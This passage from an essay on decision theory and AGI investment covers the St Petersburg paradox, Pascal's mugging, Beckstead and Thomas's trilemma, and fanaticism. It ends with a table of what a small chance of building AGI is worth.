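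The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, because no bank has unlimited money. If the bank could pay out at most $13.5 quadrillion, Stuart Russell's estimate of the value of AGI, the game's expected value would be less than $55, since each doubling of the bank's funds adds only a dollar. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, if the player thinks there is any chance at all that the bank can keep its promise, the expected value is infinite again.

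The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the winnings, his version of the game, in which the prizes start at one coin, is worth only about 2.9 coins. But if each prize is twice as satisfying as the one before, rather than twice as much money, the expected value is infinite again. Only a ceiling on satisfaction rules this out, so it matters a great deal whether people's utility has one.

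### Finite payoffs that seem impossible to refuse

Enormous finite payoffs can distort decisions almost as badly as infinite ones. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal were more sceptical, the mugger could promise more days.

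Hájek and Jackson mention the reply that some other stranger might be just as likely to reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities balance. This reply works for a mugger whose story has no evidence behind it, but less well for AGI, because AI research is more likely to produce AGI than avoiding AI research is.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty extends well beyond one odd story. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

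Any rule for judging such offers must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** The rule says to give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- **Timidity.** At some point the rule allows someone to refuse an exchange that lowers the probability very slightly, no matter how much larger the payoff becomes.
- **Inconsistency.** The rule ranks each ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first.

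A rule that is not timid recommends a series of exchanges that can bring the probability as close to zero as the devil likes. If the rule is also consistent, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. The proof doesn't assume that people maximise expected value, so rejecting expected value is not enough to avoid the problem. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the discussion of inconsistency to others. A person with inconsistent preferences might pay a little for each exchange, then pay again to get the first ticket back.

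### What the main answers cost

The simplest way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on utility, which greatly reduces the value of AGI. With the utility function from the discussion of Jones's work, in which γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise an average American's utility from 6 to 7. A 0.001 percent chance of that gain is worth giving up about 0.001 percent of a year's consumption, or roughly 40 cents.

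Beckstead and Thomas argue that a ceiling on a payoff's value leads to strange choices in other cases. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and they have to choose between two coin tosses. On the first, heads brings those 10 billion years and tails brings an hour of misery. On the second, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. They would choose the first to avoid risking the extra second, because the additional happy years would add almost no value.

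The problem is worse if the ceiling applies to the total value of the world. If civilisations in remote galaxies were already flourishing, the total might be near the ceiling, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty on Earth would add little value. A ceiling on what one person can enjoy is therefore easier to defend than a ceiling on the value of saving or creating lives. In a forecast that adds up benefits to everyone, a ceiling on each person's enjoyment doesn't justify a ceiling on the value of saving or creating lives.

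Another answer is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single outcome. "Ten years of happy life" might be likely, but it covers countless slightly different lives, each extremely unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores the best and worst extremes of a gamble except to break ties. This version still depends on an arbitrary threshold. If the threshold is 0.001 percent, a 0.0011 percent chance can justify enormous sacrifices, while a 0.0009 percent chance of something vastly better counts for almost nothing.

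Large projects with many backers make this worse. Suppose a million investors contribute equally to giving a laboratory a 10 percent chance of success. Each investor's money adds 0.00001 percentage points, which is below the threshold. If all of them ignored their own contribution, nobody would fund the project, even if everyone agreed it was worth the total cost.

The remaining answer is to accept recklessness. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends this view, which he calls fanaticism, arguing that the alternatives are worse. One drawback is that the St Petersburg game becomes better than any prize it could pay. If you had played once and won a fortune, however large, you would want to exchange it for another turn. Fanatics are also drawn to infinite payoffs, which are better than any of the finite ones they would already gamble for. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation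 that is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. It could build a utopia, but if its members were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for infinite value instead, perhaps for ever.

Fanaticism might disrupt decisions less at present. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the best way to pursue infinite value may be to help civilisation survive and flourish, which is worth doing for finite reasons too. This goal would not necessarily favour building AGI quickly. If haste increased the risk of extinction, a fanatic would have as strong a reason to delay AGI as an enthusiast claims to have for building it.

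Rejecting fanaticism completely is also hard. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that value has a ceiling. If they average this view with the opposite one, weighting each by its probability, the unlikely view decides the result, because 1 percent of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited. They could avoid this by acting only on the view they find most likely, but they would then ignore every other view they take seriously. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines two recent arguments, including one by Beckstead and Thomas. According to Hájek and Jackson's summary, it concludes that some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it.

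### The chance that physics allows infinite value

Sandberg and Manheim grant a very small chance that physics permits infinite value, but they give two main reasons why people need not let that chance control their decisions.

Sandberg and Manheim's first reason is that some probabilities are too small to mean anything. They imagine Robert, who turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 1 in 10^100 chance of $100 billion. If he really thought the chance was that small, a bank statement and the word of everyone he knew would not convince him that he had won. Even evidence that multiplied the odds by 10^50 would leave them at about 1 in 10^50. They think it would be absurd for Robert to gamble on a prize he could never believe he had received. Since the universe can supply only a finite amount of evidence, they conclude that there is a smallest probability worth considering.

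Putting a lower limit on probabilities doesn't remove the problem. The proposal generously sets the limit at one divided by the number of possible states of the visible universe, a number with about 4 × 10^122 digits. A one-in-a-trillion chance that current physics is wrong is far above that limit, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite payoff still has an infinite expected value.

Their other, stronger reason is that people can't repeat the gamble on which laws of physics are true, or hedge it in a market. People often justify maximising expected value by pointing out that luck evens out over repeated gambles. For example, someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60 percent chance of $200 if the offer came only once. If it came a hundred times, the gamble would bring $12,000 on average, compared with a certain $10,000, and would do worse less than 2 percent of the time.

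That removes one argument for letting a tiny chance of infinity decide everything, but it doesn't show what people should do instead. Beckstead and Thomas's result applies to single choices as well as repeated ones, so any rule that replaces expected value will have one of the same three faults. Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any chance that their argument is wrong brings back an infinite expected value and a problem like Pascal's. Their physics makes infinite value very improbable, but to keep infinite value from dominating decisions, they still need a ceiling on utility or a rule for ignoring small chances.

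### What a small chance of AGI is worth

In 2025 the writer Tom Phillips complained about arguments that multiply a 0.001 percent chance by a vast payoff. The table does the same multiplication with Russell's $13.5 quadrillion as the payoff. It also shows how much innovators would keep at their historical share of 2.2 percent. The cost of the work is not subtracted from any of the figures.

| Chance of success | Expected value to the world | Expected value to innovators | Expected value if the payoff is infinite |
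|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | $13,500 | $300 | infinite |
| 0.001% | $135 billion | $3 billion | infinite |
| 1% | $135 trillion | $3 trillion | infinite |
| 10% | $1,350 trillion | $30 trillion | infinite |

If the chance is 0.001 percent, the expected payoff to the world would not cover the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI alone has said it needs, and the expected payoff to innovators would cover very little of it. If the chance is 10 percent, either expected payoff would cover the cost many times over. So when the payoff is finite, an investor has good reason to find out whether the chance is 0.001 percent or 10 percent.

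The usual reply to Phillips is that people on both sides of the debate about AI believe in probabilities far above 0.001 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth from AI this century is about as likely as not. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction often put that risk at 10 percent or more. These estimates may be badly wrong, but people buy insurance against events much less likely than 10 percent, so acting on a chance that large is not like giving a wallet to Pascal's mugger.

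The reply doesn't cover every argument of this kind. An investor should count only the difference their money makes. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving anyway, and another $100 billion raises that to 50.001 percent, the investment adds only 0.001 percentage points. The same applies to a donor who hopes to reduce the risk of extinction. The risk may be 10 percent, but their donation might lower it by only a billionth of a percentage point. If they justify the donation by the trillions of future people who might live, they are relying on a tiny probability and a vast payoff after all.

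If the payoff is finite, we can calculate how much spending must raise the chance of success to be worthwhile. Using Russell's figure, spending $500 billion is worthwhile for the world if it raises that chance by more than about 0.004 percentage points. For innovators who keep 2.2 percent of the benefit, the threshold is about 0.17 points. Engineers and investors can argue about whether the money would achieve that. If the payoff were infinite, any increase would justify spending everything the world produces, and anyone with a rival plan for an infinite payoff could claim the same money.
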